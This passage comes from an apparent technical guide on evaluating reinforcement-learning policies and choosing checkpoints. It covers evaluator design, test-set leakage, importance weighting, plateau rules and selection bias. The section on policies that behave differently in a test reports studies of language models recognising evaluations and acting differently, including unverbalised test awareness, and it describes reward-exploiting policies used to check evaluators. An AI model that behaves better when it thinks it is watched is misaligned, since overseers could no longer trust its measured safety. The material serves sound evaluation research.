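The evaluator runs as a separate process. Every 50,000 steps the trainer writes a checkpoint to shared storage, and the evaluator loads it, runs the policy and stores the results. Training doesn't wait for the evaluation, and engineers can run new tests on old checkpoints. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a programming model from the maker of an AI code editor, describes the same arrangement at a much larger scale. Training, environments, inference (running the model to get its answers) and evaluations are four separate services. The training job kept running through many partial or full outages of the environment and inference services.

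A checkpoint has to contain everything the policy needs to act, including any statistics used to rescale its observations. Many trainers rescale observations using a running mean and standard deviation, and a network that learned from rescaled stock levels will place absurd orders if the evaluator gives it raw ones.

The next component is the set of environments, each with a version number that changes whenever anyone edits the simulator. Suppose version 3 ignores late deliveries and version 4 includes them, which lowers the incumbent's reward from £4,000 to £3,940. A policy that earned £4,050 under version 3 would seem to gain £110 over the incumbent if compared with the version 4 figure, but its gain under version 3 was £50. Its gain under version 4 is unknown until the evaluator has run both policies there.

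The chain then divides its eight years of sales records by date. It fits the training simulator to the first five years, uses the sixth for the validation set and keeps the last two for the final test set. With 120 stores, those two years contain 960 store-quarters, enough for the 900 the criteria require. A random split would be worse because it could put one store's Christmas week in training and the same week at a neighbouring store in the test. Stores also share weather, so the simulator draws it separately for each store-quarter. Otherwise the 900 results would be correlated and provide less information than 900 independent ones. Someone outside the training team keeps the password to the final test set.

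The evaluator also needs a schedule and a compute budget. Suppose each run saves 100 checkpoints, and simulating a store-quarter takes two seconds of processor time. Running all 480 validation store-quarters on every checkpoint of ten runs would take 267 processor-hours. The levelling-off criterion applies only to the last fifth of training, so the chain uses 60 store-quarters for each of the first 80 checkpoints and all 480 for each of the last 20, which takes 80 processor-hours. The written plan includes this schedule because adding episodes only when a checkpoint scores poorly will bias the results upward.

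For every episode, the evaluator records the checkpoint, environment version, starting state, random seed, each order and its probability under the policy, the components of the reward, and any errors. From these records the chain can compute the mean of the worst 5% or count severe shortages without rerunning the episodes. It can also read the episodes behind an unusual score. Cursor's engineers noticed during training that their model had started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal, and an average score would not have shown either behavior.

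The last part is a measure of the target objective that training does not use. For the chain, this is simulated quarterly profit, including the unpacking wages that the proxy reward omits. A separate program computes it from the episode records, and the trainer has no access to the code or the results. The measure shares the simulator's errors, so it can expose a bad policy but cannot replace the live trial. It also becomes less independent if engineers use it to choose checkpoints, because they will tend to pick policies that benefit from its errors.

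### Testing the evaluator before trusting it

An evaluator has bugs like any other software, and people are slow to look for bugs that raise the scores. To catch these bugs before training, the evaluation chain runs four policies with predictable results.

| Policy | Expected result | A likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | About £2,500 a day | Wrong environment version, or order quantities in the wrong units |
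| No orders, in a store with one product | −£9.01 a day | Stock or costs carried over incorrectly between days |
| Incumbent, compared with itself | £4,000 a day and a gain of exactly £0 in every store-quarter | The two policies are not meeting the same customers |
| Many small deliveries, designed to exploit the reward | Reward above the incumbent's, profit below it | The profit measure leaves out the unpacking wages |

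The chain can work out the second result, for a policy that never orders, by hand. The store starts with 30 units, customers ask for ten a day, each sale earns £2, each unit of unmet demand costs £1, and holding costs are zero. The policy earns £20 on each of the first three days and loses £10 on each of the remaining 88. Its total for the 91-day quarter is −£820, or an average of −£9.01 a day. If the evaluator reports £20 a day, the simulator is adding stock that the policy never ordered.

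More than one exploitative policy is worth writing. Another could stop ordering shortly before day 91. This saves holding costs but leaves the store half empty for the next quarter, which the simulator never reaches. If this policy passes, the chain needs to charge for missing stock at the end of an episode.

Repeating an evaluation measures its noise. With the same checkpoint and the same seeds, the results should match exactly, and any difference points to randomness that the seeds don't control. The chain then repeats the comparison with the incumbent 20 times with new seeds, using 45 store-quarters each time. If single differences have a standard deviation of £400, the 20 averages should have one of about £60. A figure of £120 would mean that the store-quarters are not independent, or that the £400 was too low, and in either case the planned sample of 900 is too small. (Twenty repeats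 fix the standard deviation only to within about 16%, so £65 would be no cause for alarm.)

### What common tools check by default

Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, includes an evaluation callback, which is a function that the library runs at set points during training. According to the library's *Callbacks* documentation, the callback uses a separate test environment. In the documentation's example, that environment is a second copy of the pendulum task the policy trains on, so the test covers no new conditions.

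By default, the evaluation callback in Stable-Baselines3 (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.callbacks*) runs five episodes after every 10,000 calls to the environment, or every 80,000 steps with eight parallel copies of the environment. Training pauses during each evaluation. The policy acts deterministically by default, so if the deployed version will sample its actions from the learned probabilities, the callback is scoring a different policy. The callback saves the results and the best policy only if the user names a folder. The saved policy doesn't include the observation-scaling statistics, which the user has to save separately.

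Five episodes are very few for the optional reward-threshold stop, which ends training once the best average so far reaches a value set by the user. Suppose single-episode rewards have a standard deviation of 100 points and the policy's true mean stays 75 points below the threshold. A five-episode average then has a standard error of 45 points and reaches the threshold by luck about 4.7% of the time. Over 50 evaluations, the chance that this happens at least once is 91%. With 900 episodes per evaluation, that chance would be practically zero.

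More episodes would reduce the noise, but the stopping rule would still check only mean reward, in one training run and under one set of conditions. It would not compare the policy with the incumbent, check the worst episodes or use any measure other than the reward that training maximises. The library doesn't describe the rule as a full evaluation, but readers can easily mistake "training stopped at the threshold" for "the policy passed".

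The open-source framework verl is widely used for reinforcement learning on language models. The example in its *Config Explanation*, last updated in 2026, trains a model on GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems. It validates the model on GSM8K's official test set once before training and then after every second iteration. With about 7,500 training problems, batches of 1,024 and 30 passes through the data, one run evaluates the model on the test set about 105 times after training begins. This is harmless in a tutorial, but a team that used those scores to pick its best checkpoint would have no unused test set left.

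During validation, the model gives one answer per problem and always picks the most probable next token, whereas in training it samples. A product that samples its answers would behave more like the training setting. The example logs no validation answers for review, saves no intermediate checkpoints, and ends after a fixed number of passes regardless of the scores. verl also has a separate evaluation configuration that scores a file of stored answers and reports results for each data source. This is a reasonable starting point for an independent evaluator, but the user still has to add repeated runs, tests under changed conditions and a measure of the target objective.

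### Why training and tests should use the deployed software

A language model that writes code works inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions, offers it tools such as file search, and carries out its commands. The Composer 2 results show how much the harness can affect a score. Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software problems in several programming languages, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness, while Moonshot had reported 73.0%. Composer 2 scored 73.7% in Cursor's harness, which is 8.6 points above Kimi K2.5 in the same harness and 0.7 points above the score Moonshot reported.

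Cursor's customers would use either model in Cursor's harness, so for them 8.6 is the relevant number. Some of that gain may come from practice with Cursor's tools, so it does not show that Composer 2 is that much better at programming in general. Some of the gap between the two Kimi scores may also come from the prompt, because Cursor added only a short request to solve the issue and no advice on writing or running tests. The harness can also raise a model's score. GLM-5, another open model, scored 59.6% in Cursor's harness on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 56.2% in its developer's own report.

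To keep the two settings close, Cursor trains the model against a shadow copy of its production backend, which runs the same code but doesn't serve customers. Each evaluation job uses the production backend and the editor frozen at one release, so that a change in score between two checkpoints comes from the model and not from a software update.

Cursor deliberately makes training differ from production in a few ways. It checks the form of the model's tool commands more strictly, to teach precision, and it removes certain tools to make the model easier to steer. These differences are safe only if the evaluation uses the production settings, since otherwise nobody would see how the policy behaves when the removed tools are available again.

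The tasks have to match as well. Cursor built its own benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' working sessions. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in two versions of SWE-bench. Its description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. Cursor says it is highly confident that its evaluations replicate exactly what users see. This is plausible for the software, but its engineers may ask for different things than its customers do.

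### Estimating a policy's return from logs

Some owners have no simulator they trust, but they do have records of what an old policy did and what followed. Importance weighting uses these records to estimate how a new policy would have performed. It gives more weight to the episodes that the new policy would have produced more often:

```
estimate = (1/n) · Σ w_i · G_i

w_i = product over all decisions t in episode i of
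      π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)
```

Here n is the number of episodes, G_i is the return of episode i, and π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in situation s. The environment's response probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the method needs no simulator.

Suppose a store places either a small or a large order on each of two days. The old policy placed a large order 20% of the time, and the new one would do so 60% of the time. Every large order multiplies the weight by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and every small one by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The log contains four episodes:

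| Orders | Weight | Return | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, small | 0.25 | £400 | £100 |
| Small, large | 1.5 | £500 | £750 |
| Large, small | 1.5 | £600 | £900 |
| Small, small | 0.25 | £400 | £100 |

The last column adds up to £1,850. Dividing by the four episodes gives an estimate of £462.50 for the new policy, compared with an average of £475 for the old one. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead, here 3.5, and gives £529. It has a small bias but lower variance. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of £475, so four episodes are too few to tell which policy is better.

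The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted episodes that would be as informative as the weighted ones. Here it is 3.5²/4.625, or about 2.6.

Now suppose that the fourth episode had two large orders and a return of £300. Its weight would be 3 · 3 = 9, and this poor episode would raise the basic estimate to £1,112.50, almost twice the highest return in the log. The variant would give £363, and the effective sample size would fall to 1.8. The old policy placed two large orders in only 4% of episodes, while the new one would do so in 36%. A log of four episodes has an 85% chance of containing no such episode, which leaves more than a third of the new policy's episodes unrepresented, and when one does appear, it dominates the estimate.

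The difficulty grows quickly with the length of the episode. In this example, the average squared weight is 0.8 · 0.5² + 0.2 · 3² = 2 for one decision and 2^T for T decisions, so n episodes have an effective size of roughly n/2^T. Reaching an effective size of 100 takes about 400 episodes with two decisions each, or about 100,000 with ten. With one decision a day over a 91-day quarter, it would take more than 10^29 episodes.

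If the old policy never took an action, the log has no episodes that show its effects, and the estimate omits them. The grocery chain's incumbent is a fixed rule that never varies its orders, so the chain's logs are useless for this purpose. The chain could have some stores vary their orders slightly at random for a few months and record the probability of each order. The logs would also need to include everything that influenced the orders. If managers ordered extra when they saw a storm coming and nobody recorded the reason, the weights would be wrong.

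Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier. With a cap of 2, the £1,112.50 becomes £587.50. But the cap also biases the estimate, because it reduces the influence of the episodes that most resemble the new policy. verl offers a similar cap, also set at 2.0 in its example, for weights that correct a mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. Bias may be acceptable there, since later training steps can make up for it, but a biased acceptance test can approve the wrong policy. Estimates from logs are most trustworthy for single decisions where the old policy tried every option reasonably often. In other cases, they are best used to rule out poor candidates before a small live trial.

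### When test situations leak into training or selection

A policy can do well on a test because information from the test leaked into its training. This usually happens by accident. For example, an engineer might fit the simulator to all eight years of sales data before setting some aside for testing, or use the same random seeds for training and validation.

Public benchmarks leak when their contents end up in language models' training data. Cursor points out that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, after finding that leading models could reproduce reference solutions from memory. CursorBench avoids outside leaks because its tasks come from private sessions, but Cursor also has to keep those sessions out of its own training data.

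Leakage through selection is harder to notice because the policy never trains on the test situations. Suppose the grocery chain compares 20 checkpoints on its 480 validation store-quarters, and none of them is really better than the incumbent. Each measured gain has a standard error of about £18. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will show an average gain of about £34, which is above the chain's £30 threshold. Checkpoints from one run partly share their errors, so the true inflation is smaller, but still upward. The validation set can still identify a good checkpoint, but the winner's score there overstates its gain, so the chain needs the final test set to judge whether it passes.

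Reusing the final test set also makes its results less reliable. If the chain fails a policy, retrains, and tests again on the same 900 store-quarters, the extra attempts make a lucky pass more likely, just as repeated looks at a single test do. The team also learns from each failure and may adjust the next policy to suit those quarters. Each attempt therefore needs new store-quarters.

The chain can check for unsuspected leaks by running the finished policy on a quarter that ended after training did. If the gain over the incumbent is much smaller there than on the final test set, either conditions have changed or the test was compromised. The chain should find out which before deploying anything.

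### Policies that behave differently in a test

Even when none of its contents have leaked, a test can also mislead if the policy responds to signs that it is being tested. A network can do this without anything like awareness. For example, it may behave differently in the simulator if the simulator reports stock in whole cases and real stores report single items. The chain can check for such signs by training a simple classifier to distinguish simulated observations from real ones. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen simulated observation as more likely to be simulated than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high value means that the policy could tell the two apart, but it doesn't show that the policy does so.

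The concern is more serious for language models, whose training data includes a great deal about how people test them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. The paper also reports that Needham et al. (2025), using different transcripts and questions, found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts through tools.

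These figures depend on how researchers assemble the transcripts. In a comparison of six models, every model rated conversations written by Claude models as the most realistic. The identity of the writing model accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings, when it should have accounted for none. Using another model to rewrite up to nine of the final messages did not remove the effect. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a model's test transcripts with real conversations from its own model family.

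A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think of it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of test transcripts where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of the subject, gives 10% to 15% for the same model in behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. These rates evidently depend on the test as much as on the model.

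Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of Sonnet 4.5's internal features (patterns of activity) that researchers had linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that recognising tests had been improving its conduct, although suppressing these features may have other effects too. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, by researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, likewise reports that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

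By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently. This would explain why careful studies of different models can disagree, and it makes a result for one model a poor guide to another.

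Checking a model's written reasoning for mentions of tests isn't enough, because a model can behave differently in tests without mentioning them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in real use. They resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The difference in behaviour persisted, at 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Because the researchers had trained this habit into the models, the experiment doesn't measure how common such habits are.

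*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator conducting a formal assessment of a model's alignment declined to issue a verdict because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

An owner can prepare for this by adding a criterion that compares the policy's results on two forms of the same tasks. One form looks like a benchmark, and the other copies the style, files and tools of real sessions. The policy fails if its results differ by more than a stated amount. A small difference is weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use if it identifies both forms as tests. The owner can check for this with questions like those of Li and colleagues, asked in separate sessions so that they don't alert the model during the test.

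## Deciding that training has levelled off and choosing a checkpoint

Once the evaluator has scored the checkpoints, the owner has to decide whether more training would bring a useful gain and which saved policy to keep. Many teams make the first decision by using a rule to check whether the performance curve is flat, and then simply keep the final policy.

### The usual plateau rule

A common rule stops training when the return changes by less than a small percentage for several updates in a row. Dixit and ElSheikh (2022), in *Robust optimal well control using an adaptive multi-grid reinforcement learning framework*, use it for a policy that controls wells, where injected clean water pushes contaminated water out of the ground. After each update i, they average the policy's return R_i over a fixed set of simulated rock formations and compute:

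```
δ_i = | R_i − R_(i−1) | / max( R_(i−1), ε )
```

Here ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The policy counts as converged when δ_i has stayed below a tolerance δ for the last n updates. A smaller δ or a larger n makes the rule stricter.

The rule compares each return only with the one before it, so it misses slow progress. A gain of 0.5% per update passes a 1% tolerance every time, but 100 such gains raise the return by about 65% (1.005^100 ≈ 1.65), an improvement that would be lost if training stopped at the start of that stretch. Raising n doesn't help, because every one of those updates passes. The formula also ignores the direction of the change, so a loss of 0.5% per update passes too, and after 100 updates the return has fallen by about 39%.

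Noise can cause the opposite error, in which a policy that has levelled off fails the test because it was evaluated on too few store-quarters. The grocery chain's policy earns about £4,000 per store per day, so a 1% tolerance is £40. Suppose two successive checkpoints are equally good, the evaluator scores both on the same 60 store-quarters, and the differences have a standard deviation of £400. The standard error of the measured change is then £52, and the change stays within £40 only 56% of the time, so ten passes in a row would be rare. With 480 store-quarters, a single comparison would pass 97% of the time.

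A percentage change also depends on where the reward's zero is set. Random orders already earn £2,500, so £40 is 1% of the whole reward but 2.7% of the £1,500 that better ordering has added. The rule fails when returns are negative, because the denominator becomes ε and even a tiny change gives a very large percentage. Dixit and ElSheikh avoid this problem because their return is a volume of displaced water, which can't be negative.

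Some rules use the spread of recent values instead. In *Accelerating Detailed Routing Convergence through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Khan and Rovinski (2025) train a policy that adjusts the penalties in a program that lays out the wires on a chip. They stop training when the variance of the expected return over three epochs (passes through the training data) falls below 0.01. A value that rises by 0.09 every epoch would meet this condition, even though it would rise by 1.8 over 20 epochs and no single reward exceeds 1. The expected return is also the learning program's estimate, not a measured result. Their main finding doesn't depend on the rule, since they ran the finished policy on ten unfamiliar circuits and measured an average speed-up of 1.56 times.

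### Measuring the gain over a whole window

A better test is whether the policy's improvement over a long stretch of training is smaller than the smallest gain that matters. The grocery chain's criterion, for example, is that the upper confidence limit on the rise in mean reward over the last fifth of training must be below £20 per store per day.

The last fifth of each run contains 20 checkpoints, whose validation scores each have a standard error of about £18. For every run, the chain fits a straight line through the 20 scores and multiplies its slope by 20 to estimate the rise. If the errors are independent, this estimate has a standard error of about £14. Subtracting the first score from the last would give a standard error of £26, because that calculation ignores the 18 scores in between.

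Suppose the ten rises average £8 and have a standard deviation of £15. The standard error of the average is 15/√10, or £4.74. The one-sided 95% multiplier for ten values is 1.833, so the upper limit is 8 + 1.833 · 4.74, or £16.69. This is below the £20 threshold, so training has levelled off. If the average were £12 with the same spread, the upper limit would be £20.69. The chain would extend training by half because, although the average is below £20, the data do not rule out a rise that matters.

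A policy that gains 0.5% per checkpoint rises by about £20 each time and more than £400 over the window, so it fails by a wide margin. One unusual run can also cause failure. If nine runs are flat and the tenth gains £100, the average gain is £10, but the spread between runs raises the upper limit to £28. The chain should check each run's curve before it extends all ten.

However, a run that loses £200 over the window would also pass this criterion, because an upper limit rules out only further gains. The later tests on the chosen checkpoint would keep the chain from deploying a bad policy, but it would still be wrong to describe a collapsing run as level. The chain can fix this by also requiring the lower limit to be above −£20, and can add this requirement as a dated amendment before it sees any results.

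The length of the window also matters. In a very short window, even a steady climb looks small. A very long one includes the steep early learning, so a policy that has since levelled off fails the test. Even a well-chosen window covers only the past, and a policy may stay level for a million steps and then learn a better way to order. The chain can check for this directly by extending the training. If the training schedule has already reduced the size of the updates to zero, the chain has to raise it again, or the extra steps will change nothing.

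### Whether the behaviour has settled

A level return doesn't show that the policy has stopped changing. To check this, the evaluator can keep a fixed set of states, ask successive checkpoints what they would do in each, and measure how far the answers differ. For a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, a convenient measure is the total variation distance:

```
D_k = average over states s of  ½ · Σ_a | π_k(a | s) − π_(k−1)(a | s) |
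```

The distance between checkpoint k and the one before it is 0 when they give every action the same probability and 1 when they never choose the same action. In the warehouse example, suppose one checkpoint takes the ramp with probability 0.9 at the square where the routes divide, and the next takes it with probability 0.1. The distance at that square is 0.8. If the policy is unchanged at the other 24 squares, the average distance is only 0.032, so the evaluator should also report the largest distances and the states where they occur.

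This test takes little compute because it needs no episodes, and it has no sampling noise when the network gives the probabilities directly. For numerical actions, the evaluator can use the average squared distance between the two checkpoints' choices. Khan and Rovinski compute nearly the same quantity during training, but they compare the policy with the actions in their recorded data. They stop training if the average exceeds 1.0, out of a maximum of 4 for four penalties scaled from 0 to 1. Their check detects a policy that has strayed too far from its data, but it would not detect one that kept changing within that limit.

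The chain compares neighbouring checkpoints and also the first and last checkpoints of the window. Comparing only neighbours would miss slow drift, as the plateau rule does, because small changes in one direction add up. Comparing only the first and last would miss a policy that switches back and forth and ends where it began. The states used for these comparisons should come from several checkpoints and from the incumbent, because states collected from one early policy may leave out situations that later policies reach.

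Return can stay flat while behaviour changes when several actions are equally good, or when the policy improves in some stores and gets worse in others. The change matters if the fixed reward is the same for the old and new behaviour but the owner values them differently, as with the ramp. When the distance is large, the chain checks simulated profit and reads some episodes. It doesn't reject the policy automatically, because switching between two equally good orders does no harm.

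Conversely, small differences in behaviour can build up into large differences in performance over a long episode. If a walking robot's policy gives it a 0.1% chance of falling at each step, it completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time. With a policy that raises that chance to 0.3%, it completes them 5% of the time, even though the average distance between the two policies' actions could be as small as 0.002.

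In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate an expert's movements in simulated walking tasks. The imitation error on single actions fell smoothly, but the reward over 1,000 steps swung sharply, even from one update to the next. The researchers traced the swings to the random choice of examples for each update, whose small effects the walking task amplified. They ruled out lack of data because the swings continued when they supplied new expert episodes at every training step. Larger batches and much smaller updates reduced the swings but took considerably more computing time, while larger networks and standard regularization did not eliminate them.

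### How one update can ruin a good policy

In reinforcement learning, the same sensitivity makes the result of any single update partly a matter of chance. The trainer computes each update from a random batch of recent experience, and a different batch would have produced a different policy. To measure this effect, researchers can take one checkpoint, apply a single update from each of many batches, and record the return of every resulting policy. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) builds on Rahn and colleagues (2023) and uses the spread of these returns as a measure of instability. A long lower tail of returns means that a good policy is often one update away from a bad one. Rahn and colleagues used the tail to reject risky updates, which requires running many candidate policies at every stage of training.

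Jabs and colleagues tried to get the benefit without those extra runs. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and strengthens actions that turn out better than predicted. They had the critic predict a distribution of returns instead of a single value, and subtracted a penalty from an action's estimated benefit when that distribution had heavy tails, as measured by its kurtosis. They tested this on four simulated movement tasks with ten training runs each. The table gives the standard deviation of the returns after one update, and the correlation between the critic's values and the actual returns under ordinary PPO.

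| Task | Critic–return correlation | Ordinary PPO | Rejecting risky updates | Heavy-tail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the spread by about 75% on Walker2D and Hopper and by 27% on Ant, with similar final returns. On HalfCheetah it increased the spread by 56%. Jabs and colleagues attribute the increase to the fact that the critic tracked returns well on that task and needed no correction. This explanation fits all four results, but it is still a hypothesis because only one task had a reliable critic. A standard deviation also counts updates that happen to improve the policy as instability, along with those that ruin it.

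A simpler safeguard is to test each new policy before accepting it. Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling*, run both the old and the new policy for E episodes and keep the new one only if its average return is at least as high. They report convergence up to 1.5 times faster on eight control tasks, and up to 1.75 times less variance in the return on some of them. For all T updates of a training run to have estimates within ε of the truth, with probability 1 − δ, they need:

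```
E ≥ B² / (2ε²) · ln( 2T / δ )
```

Returns range from zero to B. With B = 1, ε = 0.05, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 2,120 episodes for each policy in every comparison. A team might be able to run that many in a fast simulator, but could not on a real robot.

The guarantee also allows losses to accumulate. An accepted policy may be worse than the one it replaces by up to 2ε, here 0.1, and each later accepted update may lose as much again. If the trainer kept each accepted policy's first test score instead of retesting the policy, the total loss could not exceed 0.1, but one lucky score could then block real improvements for a long time.

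Further training can't damage a saved checkpoint, but a fragile policy may still cause problems when engineers round its weights to fit a smaller chip, which shifts each one slightly. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures fragility by adding random noise to the weights of 64 copies of a policy and increasing it until half of them can no longer do the task. Policies from evolution strategies, which learn by trying random changes to the weights, tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much noise as PPO's. The ratio varied with the return threshold for failure and the number of copies that had to fail, so an owner who uses this test has to set both in advance.

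### Choosing by last checkpoint, training data or validation data

If any update can make a policy worse, the last checkpoint may be much worse than the best one. To measure the gap, Echevarrieta and colleagues trained policies with PPO on seven simulated control tasks, from landing a spacecraft to running on two or four legs, using 30 random seeds per task and a popular library's tuned settings. They ran every policy produced during each training run from the same 500 starting states to get its reference score.

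Their measure of degradation compares the current policy with the best one so far:

```
δ_t = (best − current) / (best − min(current, mean))
```

All the terms are returns, and the mean covers every policy up to that point. If the best return so far is 100, the mean is 60 and the current return is 80, the degradation is (100 − 80)/(100 − 60), or 0.5. The degradation is 0 when the current policy is the best yet, and 1 when the current return has fallen to the mean or below.

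The median ranged from 0.02 on the landing task to 0.44 on Walker2d, a two-legged runner. The researchers divided each run into early, middle and late phases, and the median was below 0.5 in 18 of the 21 combinations of task and phase. Large drops were therefore uncommon, but on the harder tasks the policy often lost a noticeable part of its progress.

They then compared three ways of choosing a policy. The first takes the final policy from training. The second takes the policy with the highest average over the 50 most recent training episodes. The third runs each candidate on five separate validation episodes, always from the same starting states, and tests as many candidates as it can with about 20% of the resources used for training.

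The study scored each choice by placing the selected policy on a scale from 0, the worst policy of the run, to 1, the best. For the validation method, it accounted for the computing time that could have been used for more training. It also recorded how early in the run some policy first matched the selected one, since a late match means that most of the training was useful.

| | Last policy | Training data | Validation data |
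|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy of at least 0.75 | 20 of 21 cases | 20 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| First match in the last quarter of the run | 6 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 19 of 21 |

Validation chose the better policy in about 66% of its comparisons with each of the other methods and tied in another 8%. Its advantage over simply using the last policy grew with degradation. Excluding ties, it won 66% of those comparisons when degradation was low and all of them when it was high. Most of that trend follows from the definition, because high degradation means that the last policy is much worse than the best. The comparison with selection based on training data is more informative, and validation's share of wins there rose from 75% at low degradation to 92% at high degradation.

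Choosing a checkpoint by averaging the 50 most recent training episodes did little better than taking the last policy. Those episodes come partly from older policies, include random exploratory actions, and are the same episodes used to update the policy. The resulting curve was smoother than the true one and showed drops late or not at all. On two tasks, averaging over more episodes made the estimate worse because it included episodes from older policies that differed more from the current one.

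Training for too long was a second cause of the other two methods' early matches. On Hopper, a one-legged jumper, the return levelled off 31% of the way through the run on average, compared with between 68% and 85% on the other six tasks. A test for levelling off would have saved much of the Hopper training, although the point where the return levelled off varied widely from run to run.

An accuracy of 0.75 may sound better than it is, because the scale starts from the worst policy of the run. If the grocery chain's worst checkpoint earned £2,500 and its best £4,100, an accuracy of 0.9 would correspond to £3,940, which is less than the incumbent earns.

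The study covers one algorithm and seven simulated tasks. Echevarrieta and colleagues argue that the results depend on the degree of degradation and not on its cause, which is plausible but untested for other algorithms. They also chose the settings for both data-based methods by accuracy on the same tasks they report. Validation had 24 combinations to choose from and training data had six, which favours validation, though probably only slightly, because accuracy varied little among the better settings. The 20% budget was the largest they tried, so a larger one might do better still. The practical advice is still to keep a validation set and use it to choose the checkpoint, because an owner can't know the degradation in advance and measuring it takes separate evaluations anyway.

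### Why the winning score is too high

The £34 of false gain in the grocery chain's validation results came from picking the highest of 20 noisy scores. If the checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. This excess grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, from 1.16 standard errors for five to 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for the 200 late checkpoints from all ten runs.

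Real checkpoints usually differ somewhat, so choosing the highest-scoring one helps, though less than it appears to. Suppose their true gains have a standard deviation of £10 and the measurement error is £18. The highest-scoring of 20 will look about £39 better than the average checkpoint but will really be about £9 better.

With five store-quarters per checkpoint, the standard error would be £179. The checkpoint with the highest score would look about £334 better than average but actually be about £1 better, so choosing this way would be little better than picking at random. Five episodes were enough for Echevarrieta and colleagues, whose rankings from five starting states had an average correlation of between 0.84 and 0.98 with those from 500. They were choosing from whole runs that began with untrained policies, where the differences in return were large, which is much easier than telling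 apart 20 late checkpoints that have all levelled off.

The chain can test the checkpoints in two rounds. It scores all 20, runs the best five again with new simulated customers, and chooses the one with the highest second-round score. This reduces the error in comparing the leading checkpoints, but the winner's second-round score is still inflated, so the chain still reports only the result on the final test set.

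Another option is to avoid choosing and average the weights of many checkpoints into one policy. Block and colleagues kept a running average during training:

```
average ← β · average + (1 − β) · current weights
```

With β close to 1, each new set of weights moves the average only slightly, so the random parts of the updates largely cancel out. In the paper's imitation experiments, averaging removed most of the swings in reward with almost no drawback. Those policies learned from a fixed expert, while in reinforcement learning the policy also changes its own training data. The grocery chain should therefore treat the averaged policy as one more candidate and test it like the others.

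### Predicting the final level of a language model

For language models, a training run can be so expensive that the owner wants to know early where the curve will level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out mathematics problems that the model answers correctly:

```
R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )
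```

C is the computing time so far, R_C is the score at that point and R_0 is the score before training. A is the level the curve approaches, C_mid is the computing time at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The researchers measured the score every 100 steps on 1,000 problems, with 16 answers to each. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour) because including them made the fit unstable.

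In the largest test, the curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an eight-billion-parameter model, and the later scores closely followed its prediction up to 100,000. The same was true of a larger model, with a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and a run that continued to 45,000. The final level depended on the training method. Calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while several other popular adjustments mainly changed how quickly the model reached its final level. Some methods that scored higher early on finished lower, so a comparison after a short run can pick the wrong method.

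With a fitted curve, the owner can estimate how much gain remains, which a plateau test can't show. Suppose R_0 is 0.25, A is 0.61, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The score is 0.43 after 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.57 after 16,000 and 0.60 after 100,000. An owner who cares only about gains of five percentage points or more could stop at 16,000, because at most four points remain.

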